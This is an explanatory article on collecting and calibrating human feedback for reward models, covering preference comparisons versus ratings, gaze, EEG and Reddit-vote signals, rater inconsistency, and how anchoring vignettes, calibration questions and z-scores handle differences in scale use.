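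Comparisons can introduce their own bias. Raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the reply they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Second replies also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

Raters often disagreed about the direction and strength of a preference. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed too much. It also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, largely because the team had removed conflicting answers.

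To compare the formats in training, Wang and colleagues built several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One learned to predict the helpfulness rating directly, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. Others used the Bradley–Terry loss, with different ways of including the strength of the preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

- direction only: −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))
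- strength as a margin: −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)
- strength as a weight: −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The margin version pushes the rewards further apart when the preference is strong. The weighted version treats one "much better" pair like three copies of a "slightly better" pair. The models were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two replies higher.

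| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but the gap nearly disappears once the comparisons are weighted by strength of preference. This suggests the format matters less than whether training uses everything the raters recorded. The best result came from using both ratings and comparisons, which fits the finding that comparisons capture differences the ratings miss. Converting existing ratings into comparisons doesn't have the same effect, and Bradley–Terry models trained on such data did relatively poorly in the team's early experiments.

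RewardBench only tests whether a model puts two replies in the right order, so it doesn't measure the benefit of ratings recording how good each reply is. The model trained on ratings typically gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The rewards from the team's best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and could only be interpreted relative to other replies to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard every text below a fixed standard needs scores like those from the model trained on ratings.

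### Signals that ask no question

Asking readers for ratings or comparisons is slow, and having to answer may change how they read, so some researchers have tried using signals that people produce anyway. Things other than feeling also affect these signals, and researchers have so far mostly used the signals to predict ordinary labels.

**Eye movements.** *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) added gaze information to a reward model, a method called GazeReward. Two existing models, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, predicted features such as how long readers would look at each word, so nobody was recorded reading the replies themselves. The reward model received these predictions along with the text and learned from human preferences as usual.

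The team tested this with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a crowdsourced set of chatbot conversations, the best versions with gaze features picked the preferred reply 70 to 72% of the time, compared with about 66% without gaze features. On pairs made from HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, accuracy rose from 53–55% to 59–62%. The gains in the paper are relative to the baseline, so the largest for these pairs, 17%, is a rise of nine percentage points.

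Because the gaze features come from the text, they contain no information about how a particular reader reacted. At most, they add general knowledge about reading that helps the reward model make better use of the text. Real recordings would be hard to interpret for a different reason, since people look longer at words that are long, rare or confusing as well as at words that move them. A reward for long looks alone could therefore encourage awkward prose. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues avoided this by letting human preferences determine how the model used the gaze features, but they didn't train a policy with the reward.

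**Brain activity.** *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. Electrodes on the scalp measured the readers' brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), while an eye tracker showed which word they were looking at. The researchers trained a model to predict, from both the text and the EEG data, which of two sentences was "preferred".

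| Input to the model | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The noise control shows that the improvement didn't come simply from giving the model more numbers, but most of the accuracy comes from the text. The researchers built the preference pairs from existing sentiment labels, counting a positive review as preferred to a neutral or negative one whether or not the reader liked the sentence. The readers had also been trying to work out each sentence's sentiment, so the EEG data may reflect that judgement, along with attention and reading effort, rather than an emotion the sentence evoked in them.

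Harada and Oseki then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the predicted preferences, using a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the tuned model wrote more positive reviews than the original and did about as well as a version trained on people's sentiment ratings. Given the opening of a hostile review in which the reviewer asked whether we really need a 77-minute film, the tuned model wrote "Absolutely!" and praised the cast.

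*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. Users vote comments up or down, and raw scores depend heavily on the size of the community, so *KARMA* counted a comment as successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. A 5-point reply to a 10-point comment succeeds, while a 30-point reply to a 100-point comment fails. The reward model predicted this label correctly 71% of the time.

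Six language models were fine-tuned with the reward, once on ordinary chat data and once on Reddit conversations. Scores on a humour benchmark rose slightly for all six. The largest rise was from 0.498 to 0.527, and no model ended above 0.535. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell for all six after training on chat data. Three of the models improved on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit conversations, although the paper's abstract says that factuality fell in every condition.

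Votes also depend on where and when someone posts. When Scott and Roberts gave the reward model each comment's community and posting time, its F1 score for predicting success rose from 0.717 to 0.752. But this made it a worse reward for one of the two language models they tried. Toxicity in that model's output rose from 0.058 before fine-tuning to 0.100, whereas it fell to 0.041 with the text-only reward. Results for the other model were mixed. Scott and Roberts think the extra information let the reward model predict votes without learning what makes a reply suit a conversation. More accurate predictions of a signal don't necessarily make a better reward if the improvement comes from predicting something other than readers' reactions to the text.

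### Whether the answers are stable

Both questions and indirect signals are only useful if readers have a reaction definite enough to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often not the case. RLHF, they say, assumes that raters have preferences, that the task captures them, and that pooling many answers recovers the truth. Other critics had mostly challenged the pooling, while this paper challenges the first two assumptions. Its argument runs as follows:

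1. People answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.
2. People often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so the wording or format can change the result. In experiments on *preference reversals*, people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each separately.
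3. Raters can understand a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, so their disagreement isn't about the same thing.
4. Some preferences are genuine. These tend to stay stable over time and across wordings, predict what people do, and fit with their related views.
5. Developers should therefore find out which kind of answer they have before they combine answers or build models of individual raters.

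The first premise probably applies less strongly to reward data than to political surveys. A rater has two texts to compare, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably exist when one is clearly better. A reader may also know that a story was upsetting without having a prior opinion about it. But a plain notice may evoke no reaction, and a reader who has to rate it will still give a number.

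The third premise is harder to test, because repeating a question can't reveal that the reader is rating the wrong thing. Someone who always rates how strong a feeling is, when the developer wanted to know how pleasant it was, will still look consistent.

#### How they measured inconsistency

The researchers used two existing datasets, both with scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored replies from chatbots, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. For the typical rater, 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

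The PRISM figure needs caution, because similar prompts can receive different replies, and raters have good reason to score those differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs the researchers examined more closely, only 65 had the same reply. They narrowed these to 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were all identical. One person scored the same response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors (such as a careless rating) and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because they used the type of content to judge whether a stable preference was plausible. They selected only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

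PluriHarms compared seven pairs of prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. For these three, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, but 0 to a request to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

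The average ratings for these two prompts also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. The wording alone may explain the difference, as the researchers believe, or many raters may have thought the requests weren't equivalent, because increasing a reactor's power at least sounds like something an operator might want to do.

In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to be rated more harmful. Raters reversed that order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. Some of these answers may come from inattention, but the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

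#### What changes when inconsistent raters are removed

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference in average harm ratings between raters below the median for inconsistency, who gave higher ratings, and those above it. If the two groups are about equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

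To get the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority view on whether the harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 labels changed when they drew only from the consistent half of raters, and 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to add these together, since 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of labels, which is still substantial.

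It is also unclear whether the raters in the inconsistent half gave unreliable answers. For this analysis, the researchers grouped prompts by type of harm and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a group by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. They didn't use repeated questions. Someone who rates every prompt about child harm between 95 and 100 will look more consistent, and have a higher average, than someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones. This could explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) they found between inconsistency and average harm ratings.

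#### Weak preferences and unusual raters

A reader whose answer varies with context can still have a weak preference. If a reader chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's, which is a reasonable description of someone who leans towards A. Adding an equal number of random choices from people with no opinion lowers A's share to 62.5% and the reward difference to about 0.51, but A still has the higher reward.

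Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on weak preferences can be defensible, but they object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from a choice that depends on the order or wording of the options. Order and wording push many raters the same way, so collecting more answers doesn't remove this bias.

The researchers recommend letting raters say that they are unsure, whereas *HelpSteer2-Preference* forces them to choose. Forcing a choice can reveal small differences that raters would otherwise overlook. But it also makes raters with no preference appear to have one, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* discarded many pairs because the forced choices cancelled out.

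Filtering raters can also remove people who are sincere but unusual. In one of the PluriHarms pairs, both prompts asked about household objects used for self-injury, and one added that the writer wanted to avoid the risks. The researchers expected this version to seem less harmful, but 11.2% of raters scored it more than 15 points higher for harm. Those raters may have been careless or may have suspected that the reassurance was a cover story. A single researcher had decided which order was correct. The paper acknowledges that such answers could reflect unusual values and that filtering may discard valid answers, and it leaves open whether filtering improves reward models.

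Repeating questions is a safer test than measuring disagreement, because someone with an unusual but settled view will give the same answer again. *HelpSteer2-Preference* keeps only the three most similar answers, which would remove that person's answer whenever enough others agreed with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

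Repeating the same question about evoked emotion, however, doesn't recreate the same situation. A joke is usually less funny the second time, and a reader who already knows how a story ends can't be surprised by it again. A lower score on the second reading may therefore be an accurate report of a weaker feeling.

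## Whether two readers' numbers mean the same thing

Readers who answer consistently can still use numbers differently. One person might give 80 to any text that moved them a little, while another saves 80 for texts that made them cry. Averaging their scores treats both 80s as the same amount of feeling.

### The parts of a score

We can split the score s that reader j gives text i into four parts:

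s = slope_j × q_i + offset_j + personal reaction_ij + noise

Here q_i is how strongly the text affects readers in general. As before, each reader has the same slope and offset for every text. The personal reaction is the extra effect this text has on this reader. The noise is whatever would change if the reader could score the text afresh.

Suppose an elegy has a q of 70 and a plain notice has a q of 30. Five readers might score them like this:

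| Reader | Elegy | Notice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 70 | 30 | Slope of 1, offset of 0 |
| Generous | 85 | 45 | Offset of 15 |
| Cautious | 60 | 40 | Slope of 0.5, offset of 25 |
| Recently bereaved | 90 | 30 | Personal reaction of +20 to the elegy |
| Distracted | 60 | 40 | Noise of −10 and +10 |

The cautious and distracted readers give identical scores. With more texts we could tell them apart, because the cautious reader's scores would stay consistently close together, while the distracted reader's errors would go in both directions. More texts would also show whether the bereaved reader reacts strongly to everything or only to writing about death. But one ambiguity remains however many texts people score.

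### Feeling more or using more of the scale

In the running example, reader 1 gave 90 to P (the elegy), 10 to Q (the cheerful note) and 50 to R (the notice). Reader 2 gave them 52, 58 and 55. Perhaps both readers use the scale in the same way and reader 1 felt much more strongly. Or perhaps their feelings were equally strong and reader 1 spread them over 13.3 times as much of the scale, in which case reader 1's scores would follow the formula 50 + 13.3 × (feeling − 55).

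| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1's scores | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Reader 1's feelings, if the slope is 1 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Reader 1's feelings, if the slope is 13.3 | 58 | 52 | 55 |

Both explanations produce exactly the same scores. This is true of any set of ratings, because for a reader with slope b, offset a and feeling u,

b × u + a = (b / k) × (k × u) + a

for any positive number k. We can double all of a reader's feelings and halve the slope without changing a single score. In the four-part model, someone whom every text moves twice as much therefore gets the same slope as someone who uses twice as much of the scale. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call this the fundamental identification problem of scale use. People differ both in how they feel and in how they turn feelings into numbers, and the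 numbers alone can't separate the two.

Reader 1 put P first and Q last, while reader 2 did the opposite. If both give higher numbers to stronger feelings, differences in slope or offset can't reverse the order, so their reactions must differ, and only the size of reader 1's reaction is in doubt.

### The dispute over comparing feelings

Economists have argued for almost a century about whether anyone can compare the strength of two people's feelings. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. We can see what each person chooses, and each can examine their own feelings, but neither method puts the two on a common scale. Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons every day, but he regarded them as value judgements rather than scientific findings. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an essay on how to interpret happiness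 ratings, lists him among the sceptics in a long debate about the scientific value of data on feelings.

In 1938 Robbins recalled a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's ethics because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he didn't think he could refute it by the methods used to settle factual questions. The claim that reader 1 feels more is the same as the Brahmin's, and ratings can't refute it either.

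John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that we can compare feelings by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances. He argued that people's reactions follow general psychological laws, so once we allow for everything that makes two people different, we should expect them to react alike. If two people behave and express themselves identically in every way we can observe, supposing that one feels more than the other explains nothing further.

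This gives a developer a reason to consider evidence other than the ratings. If reader 1 wept over the elegy and reader 2 shrugged, we could reasonably conclude that reader 1 felt more. Robbins could object that this assumes tears indicate the same amount of feeling in both people, and he thought nobody could test that kind of assumption. Harsanyi's method also depends on how well we can imagine another person's life, and people may mistake their own reactions for someone else's. Even if the method works, it is unlikely to show whether reader 1 felt twice as much or ten times as much.

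### What an average requires

Amartya Sen showed in work published from 1970 onwards that the answer need not be all or nothing, because different ways of combining people's interests require different comparisons. Comparing *levels* means asking whether one reader feels more than another about a text. Comparing *differences* means asking whether the change from one text to another matters more to one reader than to another. In the running example, three simple rules that require different comparisons also choose different texts:

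| Rule | What must be comparable between readers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of most readers | Nothing | Q |
| Highest average score | Differences | P |
| Highest score from the least affected reader | Levels | R |

If the same readers score every text, we can compare averages even when a given score means different things to different readers, as long as a given difference between scores means the same thing to all of them. Taking 10 points off all of reader 1's scores lowers every text's average by the same amount, so P still wins. Under the third rule, the same change makes P replace R as the winner, because R's lowest score falls from 50 to 40 while P's stays at 49.

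In large datasets, however, different readers often rate different texts. Averaging then requires the readers' levels to be comparable too, because a text might score well just because its readers were generous. In both cases, each reader's scale must have equal intervals.

Sen also showed that rough comparisons can be enough. His example was Nero fiddling while Rome burned. We don't need to know exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with another Roman's suffering to conclude that the Romans together lost more than Nero gained.

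The same reasoning works for the three readers. Suppose one of reader 1's points is worth w of the others' points. Reader 1 prefers P to Q by 80 points, and the other two prefer Q by 6 points each, so P has the higher average if 80w > 12, that is, if w > 0.15. If all three felt equally strongly, w would be only 0.075 and Q would win. To conclude that P is better, a developer needs evidence that reader 1's slope is less than about 6.7 times the others', but doesn't need to know w exactly.

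### Anchoring vignettes

To get such evidence, researchers can have everyone score the same thing. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed a way to do this for surveys about politics and health. They quote Sen's example of why this is necessary. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy and life expectancy but also its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, where medical care was poor and lives were shorter, had one of the lowest. Taken at face value, these reports would make Bihar the healthier state.

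In one of their surveys, respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then answered the same question about people in short descriptions called *anchoring vignettes*, all of whom lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks certain to win. Jane's party has made the same promise but is certain to lose. Moses can't vote and thinks nobody in the government cares.

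Alison's situation is the same for every reader, so differences in her score should come from how respondents use the scale. The simplest correction replaces each person's self-rating with its position among the ratings they gave the vignettes. With these three vignettes, the new score runs from 1 for people who rate themselves below Moses to 7 for people who rate themselves above Alison. Someone who gives themselves a 3 and Jane a 4 gets a lower new score than someone who gives themselves a 2 and Jane a 1.

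In 2002, King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a widely praised election, yet the Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents. The correction reversed the order of the two countries. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% had rated themselves as having less say than Moses. The researchers had no independent measure of how much say each person had, but the corrected result fits the two countries' political systems much better.

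When scores are fine enough to treat as continuous, two vignettes can remove both the offset and the slope:

corrected score = (own score − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

The subtractions cancel the offset and the division cancels the slope. If readers 1 and 2 had both scored two suitable anchors at 20 and 80, reader 1's gap between P and Q would be 80/60, or 1.33, and reader 2's would be 6/60, or 0.10, so reader 1 would have felt more. If reader 1 had instead scored the anchors at 10 and 90, and reader 2 had scored them at 52 and 58, both gaps would be 1, and their ratings would differ only because they used the scale differently.

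The method rests on two assumptions:

- *Vignette equivalence:* apart from random error, all respondents see a vignette as describing the same level of whatever the question measures.
- *Response consistency:* each respondent uses the scale in the same way for the people in the vignettes as for themselves.

King and colleagues explain how each assumption could fail. Some respondents might think a vignette is about personal connections rather than elections, which would violate the first assumption. Others might feel inferior to the people in the vignettes and demand more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say", which would violate the second.

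Benjamin and colleagues discuss further objections from the economist Angus Deaton. A vignette leaves out most of a person's life, and respondents may fill the gaps with details from their own. They may also struggle to imagine a situation very different from theirs. In both cases, people from different backgrounds would be rating different situations. Deaton also suggested testing response consistency by checking whether people whose circumstances match a vignette give themselves the same score they give the person in it.

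### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues extended the idea to questions unrelated to anyone's life. In an online well-being survey, they asked people in the United States to rate how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on an imaginary map, using the same 0-to-100 slider as for their own happiness. The team calls any question that has everyone rate the same thing a *calibration question*. The survey had nine visual calibration questions and nine based on short vignettes, on topics such as memory. After quality checks, the main sample contained 3,358 people.

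If people bring general habits to every scale, those who rate circles as darker should also report more happiness. They did, but the correlation between people's average score on the visual questions and their average score for their own well-being was only 0.12. For the vignettes, it was 0.39. The higher figure could mean that vignettes capture how people use well-being scales in particular, or that happier respondents imagined happier lives for the people in the vignettes. The instructions had told respondents to assume that anything not mentioned was the same as in their own lives. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked about other people's lives without that instruction and got nearly identical correlations. They think respondents filled in the gaps in much the same way in both versions.

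Their model is close to the four-part model above, with an offset and a slope for each person. It assumes that these carry over from the calibration questions to people's ratings of their own lives. The estimates were:

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Typical size of a person's offset (standard deviation) | 7.9 points |
| Range of slopes that covers 95% of people | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Typical error in perceiving what is being rated | 7.1 points |
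| Typical error in giving the answer | 16.1 points |

These offsets would matter if different people scored each text. Even with five raters per text, the scores of two equally moving texts would typically differ by about 5 points because of offsets alone.

The slopes suggest that scale use can't fully explain reader 1's scores. In an extreme case, reader 1 has a slope of 1.6 and the other two have slopes of 0.4. Dividing by these slopes turns reader 1's 80-point gap into 50 and the other readers' 6-point gaps into 15. Reader 1 still feels more than three times as strongly about the choice, and P still has the highest average. The ratio of the slopes is 4, and it would have to reach about 6.7 for Q to win.

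But that range covers only the general habits people bring to every kind of question. According to Benjamin and colleagues, these account for roughly three fifths of the variation in how people use scales. The rest depends on what people are rating. For example, some readers may rate sad texts in a particular way. The 16.1-point figure for errors in answering includes these specific habits as well as slips.

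There is some direct evidence that the correction works. The team had respondents rate their height from 0 to 100 and also give it in feet and inches. The standardised relationship between the two measures, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, rose from 0.49 before the correction to 0.85 after it. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The same check can't be done for happiness or sadness, because neither has a standard unit like feet and inches.

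People's slopes also appear fairly stable. When respondents took part again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in slopes had persisted, compared with about half of the variation in offsets. A rater who seems generous one month may therefore be less so the next. Knowing raters' backgrounds helps only a little, because age, income and other such facts explained just 7% of the variation in offsets and 14% in slopes.

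Calibration questions are less useful for correcting one person's scores. Even with 18 of them, the typical error in a person's estimated slope was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38. If an estimated slope is wrongly close to zero, dividing by it produces very large corrected scores. Benjamin and colleagues therefore corrected averages, variances and correlations for the whole sample. They also reject the simpler method of standardising each person's answers, because it removes real differences in feeling along with differences in scale use.

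### The case for taking ratings at face value

Some researchers think that people use scales similarly enough for most purposes. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that this would require each person's scale to have equal intervals and each number to mean the same for different people and at different times. The Institute notes that feelings have no logical upper limit while the scale does, so two people can both answer 10 out of 10 even if one of them could feel far happier.

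*A Happy Probability* argues that researchers should ask how closely ratings meet such conditions, not whether they meet them perfectly. One reason to expect them to come fairly close is that people who answer a survey usually want to be understood, and using equal steps between the worst and best feelings they can imagine is an obvious way to achieve that. This is less convincing for a rater who must score hundreds of texts without knowing what range to expect, because the first few texts may determine what the rater means by 80.

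Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether the numbers people give their feelings predict what they do. They used about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. People who reported worse feelings about a job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave later, and worse feelings were also linked to hospital visits. The relationships were close to straight lines, so each one-point drop went with a similar rise in the chance of acting. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people can use a numerical scale for feelings successfully even though no true scale exists, and say nobody knows how they do it.

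This is good evidence that the numbers mean something, and it supports the assumption of equal steps, but it is weaker evidence that two people's numbers mean the same thing. If the slope were twice as steep for half the population as for the other half, both groups could still show a straight line, and so would the average of the two. The result also shows equal steps only if the chance of leaving rises evenly with unhappiness. People might put up with mild dissatisfaction for years and then leave quickly once it becomes severe.

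The remaining differences matter more for some questions than for others. Benjamin and colleagues' corrections cut their estimate of how much well-being varies between people by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing errors in people's answers, and the rest from correcting for differences in scale use. Correcting for scale use barely changed how life satisfaction related to income, marriage and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. People's use of the scale differed more for questions with average answers near 55, like the one on anxiety, than for those near 70, like the one on life satisfaction.

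### Why emotional texts make poor anchors

A developer who tries to calibrate raters of evoked emotion by giving them all the same few texts, as if these were vignettes, violates the assumption of vignette equivalence. Respondents who rate Moses are all estimating the same person's situation, as described in the vignette, whereas readers who rate an elegy are reporting their own reactions, which can differ in strength.

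The bereaved reader in the first table has a slope of 1 and no offset, but gave the elegy 90 instead of 70 because of a personal loss. If we use the elegy and the notice as anchors, the reader appears to have a slope of 1.5 and an offset of −15. Suppose the reader then accurately gives a third text 60. The correction changes this to (60 + 15) / 1.5, or 50. The reader's grief over the elegy has lowered the corrected score of a text that may have nothing to do with death.

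Using more anchor texts would help if personal reactions averaged out across them, but they don't average out for a reader who reacts strongly to all sad writing. That reader's ratings would look just like those of someone who uses more of the scale.

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, mentions that researchers can use public records to check survey answers about whether people voted, and medical tests to check answers about health. But no record or test shows how sad a reader should feel at an elegy. Developers could instead have raters score a description of a reader's reaction, such as "Anna stopped twice because she was crying", but some raters would assume that Anna cries easily, and others that she rarely does. Circles avoid this problem because they evoke little emotion, but for the same reason they can't reveal habits that apply only to emotional texts.

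### Different reactions to the same news

The difficulty would be minor if readers mostly felt the same about a text and differed only in how they scored it. Hu and Collier (2025) collected data that bear on this in *iNews*, by showing 291 people in the United Kingdom screenshots of Facebook news posts, including the pictures. Each person saw about 50 of the 2,899 posts, so each post had about five readers. The readers rated their valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7 and chose the emotion that best described their reaction. They also said how relevant the post was to them and how likely they were to share it. A separate questionnaire covered their background, politics, personality, news habits and trust in different outlets.

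Hu and Collier then tested how well different kinds of information explained the arousal ratings:

| Information used | Variation in arousal explained |
|---|---|
| The post | 13.1% |
| The post and 47 facts about the reader | 28.6% |
| The post and the reader's identity | 31.7% |
| The post, the 47 facts and the reader's ratings of three standard emotional texts | 32.8% |

In the second of these models, the 47 facts explained 15.2% of the variation, slightly more than the posts did on their own. Income was the most informative single fact, and it explained only about 1%.

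We can't tell from the analysis how much of the 15.2% comes from differences in feeling and how much from differences in how people use the scale. The model used the facts to predict whether a person's ratings were higher or lower across all posts. Someone who gives high ratings throughout may be easily stirred or may just prefer high numbers, and income or personality could be related to either. Ratings of the three standard texts don't separate these explanations, because the texts are emotional themselves and a high rating could come from a strong reaction or from a generous use of the scale.

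The choice of emotion is better evidence that readers react differently. If one reader picks "sad" and another picks "angry", it is hard to see how a different slope or offset could be the cause, because the answers contain no numbers. Agreement on these choices was only 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.47 for valence, 0.20 for dominance and 0.15 for arousal. Some of the disagreement over emotions must come from careless answers, or from readers who felt two things and had to pick one.

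About two thirds of the variation in arousal remained unexplained when the model included both the post and the reader's identity. The unexplained part includes both personal reactions to particular posts and noise, which can't be separated because readers didn't rate the same post twice.

Twenty of the readers also answered open questions about their reactions. One attributed a strong response to some stories to growing up during the Cold War. Another didn't believe much of what appears on Facebook, so was less affected by it. If that person gave low arousal ratings throughout, a correction for offset would raise those ratings to match everyone else's, even though they were accurate.

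## Methods for putting raters on a common scale

Before combining raters' scores, developers often adjust them so that a generous rater's 80 and a strict rater's 60 can count as the same verdict. Any adjustment has to attribute some differences in scores to raters' scoring habits and others to their reactions to the text, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is which. The simplest methods apply a fixed formula to each rater's scores. Others estimate a rater's habits by comparing raters who scored the same texts, or use what raters wrote about their scores.

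### Subtracting each rater's mean

Subtracting a rater's average from each of their scores removes the offset:

corrected score = score − rater's mean

A corrected score of +10 means the rater scored the text 10 points above their own average. The method assumes that the texts each rater scored were equally moving on average, and that all the raters would have been equally moved by the same texts. Any difference between the raters' averages must then come from how they use the scale.

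When every rater scores every text, this correction can't change the order of the average scores. In the running example, readers 1, 2 and 3 have averages of 50, 55 and 52. Subtracting these lowers every text's average by 52.3, so P goes from 63.7 to +11.3, R from 52.3 to 0 and Q from 41.0 to −11.3.

When raters score different texts, the order can change. Suppose a harsh rater and a lenient rater both score one text, and each also scores a text that the other doesn't see:

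| | Shared text | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater | 45 | 50 | – |
| Lenient rater | 60 | – | 58 |

T's raw score is 8 points higher than S's. But the harsh rater gave the shared text 15 points less than the lenient rater did, which suggests adding 15 to S's score. That brings S to 65, 7 points ahead of T. Subtracting each rater's mean also puts S ahead, at +2.5 to T's −1, but only by 3.5 points. A good score for S raises the harsh rater's mean, so subtracting that mean removes part of S's lead. This effect shrinks as raters score more texts.

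Subtracting each rater's mean score fails when raters receive texts of different quality. Suppose two raters use the scale identically. One reads three skilful elegies and gives them 70, 75 and 80, while the other reads three clumsy ones and gives them 30, 35 and 40. Subtracting the means turns both sets into −5, 0 and +5. The best clumsy elegy now scores 10 points higher than the worst skilful one, although it originally scored 30 points lower.

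*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) points out that a rater with an unusual average may have judged every item correctly but received an unusual set of items. The researchers therefore adjusted each rating by the average for its item before comparing raters, and concluded that rater bias in their data was not severe.

Assigning texts at random helps only if each rater scores enough of them. If the texts' true effects have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average effect of four random texts will typically differ from the average of all the texts by 7.5 points. Benjamin and colleagues estimated offsets of about the same size in their survey (7.9 points), so correcting for raters' offsets could add about as much error as it removes. With 36 texts per rater, the typical error falls to 2.5 points.

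Multiplying can work better than subtracting if the scale has a natural zero. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) studies ratings of machine translations in which raters mark errors, and each error adds to a penalty. Harsh raters give larger penalties, so they dominate a simple average. One correction in the study multiplies each rater's scores by a number that gives all raters the same mean. If a harsh rater averages 8 penalty points and a lenient one 2, multiplying by 0.625 and 2.5 brings both to 5, and a translation without errors keeps its score of 0. For evoked emotion, zero could mean that a text had no effect, but raters would have to agree on what counts as no effect.

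### Dividing by each rater's spread

A *z-score* removes the slope as well as the offset:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's scores spread around their mean. After the division, every rater's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the running example, the standard deviation is 32.7 for reader 1 and 2.4 for each of the others.

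| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1's z-scores | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Reader 2's z-scores | −1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |
| Reader 3's z-scores | −1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |
| Average z-score | −0.41 | +0.41 | 0 |
| Average raw score | 63.7 | 41.0 | 52.3 |

The z-scores reverse the order. Reader 1's 80-point gap between P and Q now counts as much as another reader's 6-point gap, so the two readers who prefer Q outweigh reader 1. If reader 1 did feel much more strongly than the others, that information is lost.

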